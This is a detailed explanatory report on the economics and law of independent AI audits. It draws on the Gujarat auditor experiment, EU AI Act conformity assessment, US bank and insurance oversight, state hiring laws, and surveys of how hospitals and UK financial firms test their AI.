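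In theory, audits could spread without a law requiring them. If six of ten vendors are good and buyers can't tell which, each vendor has a 60% chance of being good. Once three good vendors pass a perfect audit, only three of the other seven are good, so the chance for each of those seven falls to about 43%. That gives the remaining good vendors more reason to commission audits. If audits cost nothing, this would continue until only the bad vendors had not passed one.

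Voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points to sellers who disclose selectively, bury bad news or make their products hard to compare. Cost is another obstacle, since a good vendor with a tenth of the sales would gain only $20,000 from the strict audit and so would stay silent, as the bad vendors do. Buyers also have to treat silence as a warning, and they may not. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), a study of data security and privacy labels, found that people had an intermediate level of trust in AI products without a label.

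Another problem is that errors often harm people other than the customers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that customer demand cannot strongly motivate safety when third parties bear the risk. Suppose an audit of hiring software costs $60,000 and would save the employer $20,000 in bad hires and save rejected applicants $200,000 in lost wages. The audit is well worth doing overall, but the employer will not pay for it because its own savings are less than the cost.

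The theory does not always predict too few audits, however. Part of what a good vendor gains from an audit is sales taken from rivals, which do not benefit society as a whole. In the example with q at 0.6, average trust across all vendors is the same before and after the audits. Society gains only if buyers drop bad systems, vendors fix them, or good vendors stay in business. The case for more audits is therefore stronger for hiring software than for software whose buyer suffers most of the harm.

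### Whether labels raise trust

Erlei and colleagues tested how people use imperfect information about the quality of AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could answer each one alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

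Some groups saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, so in the formula a is 1 and b is one third. With six bad systems out of ten, a high score raised the chance that a system was good from 40% to 67%. This made using AI better than answering alone for a typical participant, whereas without the scores it was worse.

The scores helped people choose better systems and earn more, although the benefit shrank when nine of the ten systems were bad. They did not increase the share of decisions that people handed to AI. One group also saw each system's data quality, which identified the good systems with certainty, but still delegated only about 58% of its decisions to them. It earned about 20% less than it would have by delegating every decision. If buyers behave like this, a truthful badge will mostly move customers from bad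 vendors to good ones, and audits may not lead people in a sector to use more AI. The experiment had no real sellers, though, and an accuracy score is simpler than an audit report.

Studies that ask people about their trust find larger effects. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with fictional AI systems. Participants in the first two imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to evaluate applications, and some saw a "trustworthy AI" certification label with an explanation. In the third, the system either evaluated job applications or recommended music. All participants rated their trust and willingness to use the system on seven-point scales.

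| Participants | Label | Effect on trust in the system's competence | Effect on willingness to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| The same 232 | With seven principles listed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 846, chosen to resemble the UK population | With seven principles listed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

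The UK result is the most useful because its sample was the largest and most representative. The label had a much smaller effect there than in the second experiment. The UK researchers told everyone that certification labels existed and said when a system lacked one, which should, if anything, have widened the gap between labelled and unlabelled systems. The label worked about equally well for job applications and music recommendations, which suggests that people were not thinking hard about what the certifier would need to check in each case.

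The UK study also found that people who had seen a labelled system rated the competence of a different, unlabelled system 0.30 points lower than people who had seen no labels, and were 0.29 points less willing to use it. This supports the idea that each audit puts pressure on vendors that have not had one. The effect is modest, however, and vendors seldom say that their real products have no certificate.

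None of the three experiments shows whether the trust was deserved, because the systems did not exist and participants had no performance to compare with the label. In the UK study, the researchers told participants that a panel of experts had verified the labelled system, which is close to telling them that b is low. Outside an experiment, buyers have to decide whether to believe the certifier. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification more than other kinds of seal, but understood it least.

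Labels can probably raise stated trust, but the size of the increase depends on the issuer and the audience. In these studies, individuals answered questions about products they would use or that would be used to judge them. A hospital's purchasing department could respond quite differently, because it can ask for the full report and question the auditor.

The results also suggest that vendors have an incentive to choose lenient auditors. If people respond to a label without knowing how strict the certifier was, a lenient auditor's label can raise trust nearly as much as a strict one's, and the vendor is less likely to fail the audit.

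### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of this worry comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order there has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by auditors they choose and pay. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off auditors for false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

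Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator for two years. They randomly split 473 plants into two nearly equal groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For each plant in the other, the researchers picked an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

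Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of plants above the limit and only 19% in that range. Reporting a number just under the limit was presumably an easy way to avoid attention.

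Across all the pollutants, about 56% of readings at these plants were within the limit, but auditors reported about 84% as compliant. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The difference came more from incentives than from the choice of auditors. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the central pool was paying.

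We can roughly estimate b in the formula from these results if we assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Auditors paid by the plants passed about 65% of the readings that should have failed (b = 0.65), and auditors under the new system passed about 14% (b = 0.14). This drop is nearly as large as the difference between the lenient and strict auditors in the example. A report of compliance was correct about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one.

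Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). That figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the influence of the most extreme readings is limited. The improvement came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on extreme violations, which gave the worst polluters more to fear from honest reports. The regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but it threatened or took such action in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

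The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported jumped when this pay began in the second year, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and do no more work. And as long as plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks.

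### What carries over to AI

The experiment's closest parallel with AI audits is the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict exists in every third-party audit market, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. Most outside audits of algorithms now work the same way. The experiment is good evidence that professional rules and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep auditors honest, and it supports proposals to stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

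The effect may not be the same size for AI audits. In Gujarat, some auditors seem to have made up numbers for a few hundred dollars per audit. An AI auditor with a reputation among large clients has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, although they add that US financial history shows this is not reliable. Leniency in AI audits may also be subtler. The hospital's auditor could report a true catch rate on records where the model happens to do well, and a back-check that repeated the same test would confirm the number, so the second team would need to choose its own records.

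Back-checks also need something to measure. Chimney emissions have a legal limit, and a second team can measure them with a standard instrument. A second team could also recalculate the hospital model's catch rate if the hospital had kept good records, but it could not easily verify a conclusion that the hospital's governance is "adequate", because honest auditors might disagree. An audit based on interviews and documents, like AstraZeneca's, would be especially hard to back-check.

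The experiment also relied on a law requiring plants to submit an audit. Even so, between 26% and 36% of each group failed to do so in a given year, sometimes because they disputed that the rule applied to them. A company that commissions an AI audit voluntarily could cancel it if assigned a strict auditor. Central payment and random assignment therefore suit mandatory audits best, although a large buyer such as a public health service could impose these arrangements on its vendors.

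Even then, someone has to act on the reports. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI vendor whose customers have signed five-year contracts may have little to fear from a bad audit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the arrangement cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. An AI auditor may need months to understand a client's systems, so randomly assigning auditors every year would waste effort. The researchers suggest longer assignments in financial auditing for similar reasons.

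### Why demand is low

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (March 2026) examines why organisations seldom pay for outside checks, which the Partnership considers valuable. The Partnership, which brings together industry, academia and civil society, concludes that regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand. It expects demand to grow as auditors improve and organisations learn more about the risks of AI.

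Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* gives the Partnership's reasons for the low demand. Organisations face unclear regulatory expectations, know little about what outside assurance can offer or about the risks of new systems, and worry about exposing proprietary technology. For the hospital, ignorance of the risks makes the $96,000 benefit look smaller, and fear of exposure adds to the $60,000 cost. Unclear rules leave it unsure whether a regulator will give any credit for the result.

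Pratt argues that deployers do care about risk, and blames an immature market. That is plausible, but organisations can care about risk and still underinvest when other people bear most of it. Better information would not persuade an employer to commission an audit that mainly benefits rejected applicants, but a legal duty or liability for the harm might.

Improving auditors could also be circular, because buyers want better auditors before they will pay for audits, but auditors need paying clients to improve. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by Resaro, a firm that sells assurance, lists the remedies the Partnership recommends, including assurance requirements in government procurement and funding. A government that bought only audited systems would give auditors steady work and could reject lenient auditors.

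At a workshop in Glasgow that the Partnership ran with the UK's National Physical Laboratory, organisers asked which actions could best increase demand. Legislation was the most popular answer, chosen by 46% of the 76 respondents, followed by more transparency through registers of AI uses and incident reporting, chosen by 41%. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for organisations whose systems had passed a check. The respondents were interested enough in assurance to attend, so the poll is weak evidence of what would persuade a reluctant hospital. Assurance providers also told Pratt that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, although that is when a model's performance is likely to change.

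### Why insurance is not yet a ready lever

Insurance looks like a natural solution because an insurer loses money when it trusts a bad system. Suppose a bad system leads to $1 million in claims and a good one to none. If a system has a 60% chance of being good before any audit, the insurer should expect $400,000 in claims without an audit, about $372,000 after a pass from the lenient auditor, and about $129,000 after a pass from the strict one. It could therefore offer a large discount for a pass from the strict auditor, which would give the vendor a reason to choose that auditor. The insurer would also have a reason to learn which auditor was strict.

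This has worked with older technologies. AI Frontiers recounts that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association two years later. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that US state and local governments almost always adopt the industry's model safety codes, because insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces them and use the grades to set prices.

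AI insurers do not yet have the same information. To calculate the discount, an insurer needs to know how often systems that passed a given auditor's checks went on to cause losses, and few auditors have a long enough record to show this. The Partnership on AI says that insurance is "not a ready-made lever", because insurers need many of the same things that auditors lack. It expects the two industries to help each other develop over time.

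Insurers also struggle to assess AI systems from the outside. Insurance Thought Leadership notes that they may learn something from a public chatbot about its resistance to malicious instructions, but nothing about what an AI agent has authority to do or what happens when it makes a wrong decision. Policyholders hesitate to share that information because they fear the insurer will use it to dispute a claim. An independent auditor could examine the system and give the insurer only the results it needs, but a policyholder that fears a dispute will worry about those results too.

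Specialists disagree about how much insurers will do even when the market matures. LawAI quotes Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI coverage in ways that encourage companies to reduce safety risks, and then presents the opposing case. Some advocates have a commercial interest. In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl praises the Partnership's report on behalf of Armilla, which is building AI liability insurance. Armilla's head of distribution attended a workshop that informed the report.

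Insurance has a narrower reach than audits. The Partnership expects it to deal mainly with legal liability. If a model misses a patient's deterioration, the patient may sue the hospital, so the hospital's insurer has a reason to ask about the model. But an employer's insurer can ignore a fault in hiring software if the applicants it rejects never learn that software rejected them, because they will not sue.

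## Legal texts that require or reward an outside check

When hiring software wrongly rejects people, most of the harm falls on them, so the employer has little reason of its own to pay for an audit. A law can supply a reason in four ways. It can order an outside audit, or forbid the sale of a product until an outside body approves it. It can call for an independent check but let the organisation's own staff carry it out. Or it can leave testing optional but let a court count it in the organisation's favour.

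| Legal trigger | Example | Who does the check | Consequence of skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory outside audit | Very large online platforms in the EU | An auditor the platform hires | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Approval by an outside body | Most AI medical devices in the EU, from August 2028 | A designated body the manufacturer hires | No lawful sale, and a possible fine |
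| Independent check that can stay inside the firm | Credit models at large US banks | Bank staff or outsiders | Since April 2026, none for that alone |
| Optional testing that helps a legal defence | Hiring software in California | Anyone | A weaker defence against a discrimination claim |

### Mandatory audits

The best-known American example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit of their automated hiring tools every year (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

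The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Much of what they do depends on AI that chooses what people see. Each provider must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor cannot have sold related services to the provider in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The provider must publish the report within three months of receiving it, leaving out confidential parts, and explain how it responded to the recommendations.

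*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, also makes these audits part of the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a very large platform. Regulators can still investigate for themselves.

The rules on fees and side business address real conflicts of interest, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. Similar safeguards did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The platforms' auditors must at least expect outsiders to read their reports.

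### Who assesses a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure showing that a product meets legal requirements, only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the vendor. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, trace the routes, which a provider can work through in order:

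1. Is the system a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and do those laws require an outside body to assess the product? If so, the system is high-risk. The provider follows the product's usual procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added.
2. If not, does the Act's Annex III list the system's use? The list includes biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. A system outside it needs no conformity assessment.
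3. If the use is on the list, does the system materially influence decisions? A provider may conclude that a system doing a narrow procedural task does not, and so is not high-risk. It must document that conclusion and register the system. Software that profiles people, as most hiring software does, cannot use this exemption.
4. Is the use biometric? If so, the provider may need an outside body. For every other use on the list, the provider assesses its own system.

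The outside body is called a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device in class IIa, IIb or III | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device in class I, unless sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Nobody under the AI Act, unless Annex III lists its use | No date |
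| Biometric system that fully follows recognised standards | Provider or notified body, at the provider's choice | 2 December 2027 |
| Any other biometric system | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Software for hiring, education or credit scoring | Provider | 2 December 2027 |

The medical device rows follow a table from the EU's medical device coordination group, reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The hospital's deterioration model would almost certainly fall above class I, because a patient could die if an alert were missed. To sell it in the EU, the vendor would need a notified body to examine it against the AI Act's requirements and the device rules together. The 2026 amendment expanded that examination to include assessment and continuing surveillance of the vendor's quality management system. But the notified body doesn't check whether the nurses on a particular ward respond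 to the alerts, because it examines only the product and its maker, so the hospital would still have a reason to commission its own audit.

The biometrics category covers remote identification (such as face recognition in a street), sorting people by their biometric traits, and emotion recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of such a system may assess itself if it fully applies harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. If the standards do not exist or the provider applies only some of them, it must use a notified body, unless the Commission has issued substitute specifications and the provider follows them.

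The standards are late, so a vendor of face recognition should expect to need an outside check for now, though it may be able to do without one once they are available. This makes some sense, because a precise standard leaves the vendor less room to choose a test that favours its product. But Gujarat's pollution limits were also precise, and auditors who answered to the plants still reported false numbers.

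When a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities and the notified-body procedure applies, a public authority assesses it instead of a notified body, so the provider cannot choose its assessor. The 2026 amendment also makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires of systems that its AI Office supervises, which include many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. For other systems, the provider can choose any notified body designated for that type of AI, and pays it under a contract. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and bars them from consultancy that would compromise their judgement. Even with these rules, the arrangement is grade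 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

### Why hiring software escapes

A vendor of hiring software checks its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the software complies. In ISO's terms, this is a first-party check. It can be rigorous, and the vendor risks a fine if the declaration is false, but nobody outside the company has to examine the software before employers start using it.

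This is nearly the opposite of what would make economic sense, since an employer has less reason than a hospital to look for faults unprompted. Part of the explanation is that the product route borrows its classification from older safety laws, which already required outside assessment of riskier devices. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this borrowing gives too little weight to risks specific to AI, and doubt that some of the borrowed procedures suit AI systems. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees assessors, but write in their own names.

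The capacity of notified bodies is another constraint. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other uses on the list without a new act of Parliament, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies could handle the extra work. If a few inexperienced assessors had to review many hiring systems at once, they might issue certificates without checking the systems thoroughly.

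A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for product AI and four for the listed uses. Providers register most systems with listed uses in an EU database, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the full assessment. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

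### The dates have moved

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products by a year, to August 2028. The European Union says the main reasons are late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The amendment also clarifies a large exception. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline, in August 2030. The exception gives vendors a reason to launch early and to put off major redesigns, including ones that would make a system fairer.

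Notified bodies already designated under product laws such as the medical device rules can assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, an association of medical device notified bodies, warns that entirely new designations may be unavoidable.

Some AI in products may leave this system. The amendment transferred machinery to its own sector's rules, and the Commission is to write matching AI requirements that apply by August 2028. The Commission can also limit AI Act requirements for other products whose own laws give equal protection. For medical devices, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR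 revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since approved revisions that largely keep the proposal. A manufacturer planning for 2028 therefore cannot be sure which law its notified body will apply.

### Validation inside US banks

US bank regulators have long wanted someone other than a model's builders to check it, but they have not insisted that this person come from outside the bank. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this approach in guidance in 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

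The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank that others, such as the lending department, act on what they find.

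For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, validators examine why the developers chose its data and assumptions, then compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Monitoring continues afterwards, because a model built in good years may do badly in a recession. Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the bank should explain the model's limits to the people concerned and consider restricting its use. Banks don't have to repeat the work at fixed intervals or publish it.

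The 2011 guidance advised that validators should generally not have developed or used the model, and should have no stake in the verdict. In the new, looser text, the agencies write that quality depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. That is true up to a point, since a colleague may do more careful work than an outsider. But the looser wording also makes it easier for a bank to defend using a validator who reports to the same manager as the developer.

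Banks often buy models from vendors that withhold the code or data. Bank regulators still expect these models to be validated, by the bank or an outsider, and advise banks to learn how the model works, monitor it and compare its outputs with real outcomes. A hospital that lacks the code or data for its model predicting patient deterioration could do much of this too.

The larger change is that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 text had no size threshold, as Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, points out. US banking is now better evidence that large firms can organise independent validation than that a regulator can require it.

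The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a bank's conventional credit score but not an AI agent that handles loan applications. The agencies leave controls for the excluded systems to each bank's own governance. In April they said they planned to seek public comment on how banks use AI.

Even a thorough validation may not show whether a model treats applicants fairly. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so validators naturally check whether the scores predict repayment. A model could predict repayment well among people who received loans and still reject reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood. Fair-lending law still applies to the bank, and a report that the model is sound does not establish whether the bank complies with it.

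### Insurance regulators as examiners

In US insurance, the regulator usually carries out the outside check. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have since issued it. It tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI, including testing and oversight of vendors, and warns that examiners may ask to see the records. It does not require an insurer to hire an auditor or publish its results. A state that finds unfair discrimination can use its ordinary powers under insurance law.

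In 2021, Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination through algorithms and outside consumer data. Its first rules required life insurers to have a governance framework and send the state a yearly compliance report. The insurer's own staff can do the work behind the report.

The NAIC also designed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool and scheduled a pilot with a group of states for 2026. The tool is a set of questions about how many AI systems an insurer uses, how the insurer governs them, which are high-risk and what data they use. The answers could give examiners the inventory of AI systems that many organisations lack. But the insurer supplies those answers, so the tool becomes an independent check on a model only if an examiner then tests the answers.

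An insurer does not choose its state examiner, so it cannot replace a strict one with a lenient one. This avoids the conflict of interest that undermined the audits in Gujarat, although ISO would still class the examiner as a second party.

### California's reward for testing

California's civil rights regulator adopted rules on automated hiring systems that took effect in October 2025. The rules do not require employers to test for bias, but evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when an applicant claims discrimination. Relevant factors include the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response. Employers can test their own systems on any schedule and need not publish anything, but they must keep the relevant records for four years. State lawmakers were also advancing bills in July 2026 that would impose testing requirements, according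 to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

A rule like this makes an audit more valuable to an employer. In the earlier example, an audit of hiring software cost $60,000 and saved the employer $20,000 in bad hires. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a discrimination claim that would cost $1 million if the employer lost, and that good evidence of testing cuts the chance of losing from 60% to 30%. The evidence is then worth $30,000, which brings the audit's total benefit to $50,000, still $10,000 less than its cost. If a claim were twice as likely, the evidence would be worth $60,000, the total benefit would be $80,000, and the audit would be worth commissioning.

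Notice laws can increase demand for audits even when they don't mention them, because applicants who know that software scored them are more likely to sue. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell applicants and employees about automated decision tools, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, although the law does not require bias audits, as Cunningham and Witt explain. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. The state also requires notice to employees, but has postponed the detailed rules on how to give it.

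An employer that doubts it could fix a problem may still prefer not to test for it, like the hospital that fears a lawsuit. California's rule weakens that incentive by letting a lack of testing count against the employer too. The size of this effect will depend on how courts weigh a missing test against one with bad results.

The rule also gives little guidance on who should test. A vendor's polished summary and an outsider's study of the employer's own applicants both count as evidence. The summary is cheaper, and although a judge could give the study more weight, an employer choosing between them has to guess how much more.

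### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required organisations using such systems to manage their risks and assess their impact. Courts would have presumed that organisations that complied had taken reasonable care. That presumption was a stronger reward for internal checking than California's.

Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new approach as one of transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law covers tools that materially influence important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, health care and insurance.

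When such a tool contributes to a rejection, the employer must describe the tool's role to the applicant within 30 days, according to CFO Dive (2026). A notice about one decision cannot show whether the tool rejects women more often than men, which would take the records of many applicants. The law is due to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, so a Colorado employer still has some reason to test the tool for it.

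### From legal duty to actual audit

A legal text is good evidence of when the law requires an audit, from whom, and on what terms. For example, EU law will let a hiring vendor assess itself in 2028 unless the Commission changes the procedure. The text still needs checking against its latest amendment, because the AI Act as passed in 2024 contains dates that have since changed, and Colorado's 2024 law sets out duties that never applied to any employer.

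The text of a law is poor evidence of whether audits take place. In Gujarat, many plants failed to submit their yearly audit despite a court order. In New York, the state comptroller concluded that the city had no effective system for enforcing its hiring law. Organisations also commission audits that no AI law requires, as AstraZeneca did in 2021. Finding out how often organisations check their AI requires asking them or looking for the reports.

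## Surveys and interviews on how organisations check their AI

The best evidence on how often organisations check their AI comes from two surveys, one of US hospitals and one of British financial firms. Both rely on self-reporting. Evidence on why organisations do or don't hire outsiders to check their AI comes mainly from interviews with the firms that sell these checks.

### What US hospitals report

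A widely quoted study by Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, found that 61% of US hospitals check their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These models predict, for example, which inpatients will deteriorate and who will miss an appointment. The study used answers to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association.

According to the trade outlet MedTech Dive, these percentages are shares of the hospitals that use predictive models, not of all hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) applies them to 2,425 hospitals that it describes as using models, but 2,425 is the number that gave a usable answer on whether they used any, and only 1,696 of those did. After weighting the answers to represent the whole country, Nong and colleagues estimated that about 65% of hospitals used models. So roughly 40% of all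 US hospitals used models and checked their accuracy, and 29% used models and checked them for bias.

It also matters how many of its models a hospital has to check before it counts. The survey asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI someone had evaluated on the hospital's or health system's own data, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, break down the answers for the US government office that funded the survey:

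| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that reported checking | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Some or a few models for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Some or a few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| All or most models after putting them into use | Not asked | 58% |
| Some or a few models after putting them into use | Not asked | 20% |

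The figures for "all or most" in 2023 nearly match the 61% and 44% in the earlier study, which suggests that Nong and colleagues counted only hospitals that checked most of their models. If so, about half of the 56% of hospitals not counted as checking for bias had still checked at least some models for it.

The share of hospitals that checked any models for bias hardly changed, at 73% in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The large apparent improvement in the 2024 figures seems to have come from hospitals that already tested a few models and went on to test more. However, the two surveys did not reach exactly the same hospitals, and the response rate fell from 58% to 51%.

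### Which hospitals check more

Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used models from their electronic health records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger health systems also tested more. This is probably partly because a hospital able to build a model already has the data and staff to test one. But it means testing is least common where the hospital knows least about how the model works. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor.

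Chang and colleagues report similar gaps in the 2024 survey, in which small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check accuracy and bias locally. These hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI. 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in a system, so some of the hospitals least able to test models do not yet use them.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong and her team suggested for why hospitals skip thorough checks: the checks cost money, and some hospitals lack the technical skill, underestimate the possible harm, have no financial incentive or believe that nobody requires the work. These are the researchers' explanations rather than answers from hospitals, so they do not show which reason matters most.

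Money alone would not solve the problem for a very small hospital, which may have too few deteriorating patients in a year for even a good auditor to measure precisely what share of them the model catches. Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their validation data and that vendors supply ready-made tools for local testing. They also question whether hospitals without the resources to evaluate an AI system safely should be using it. That is a fair question about a model used to decide which patients get a nurse's attention, but less so about one used to fill empty appointments.

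### Financial firms and the systems they buy

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's fourth survey of AI with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another financial regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers and other firms replied, 105 of which completed the full version. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

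| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that came from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Share of high-materiality AI systems that came from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

High-materiality systems are those that firms consider most important. In the survey, "third-party" systems are those from outside suppliers, and the term is unrelated to third-party audits. In 2024, third-party systems made up about the same share of high-materiality systems as of all systems. By 2026, they were clearly over-represented among high-materiality systems. The regulators caution against direct comparisons because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed, but an 18-point rise is large enough that it probably reflects some real change.

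For the systems they bought, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts. A bank that does only this is in much the same position as the hospital that accepts its vendor's claim that the system catches 80% of deteriorating patients. A contract may make the vendor pay if the system fails, but it does not show whether the system works. Someone independent of the vendor may still have checked some of these systems, since a vendor's assurance can include an outside auditor's report, and a bank can run its own tests as well as rely on a contract.

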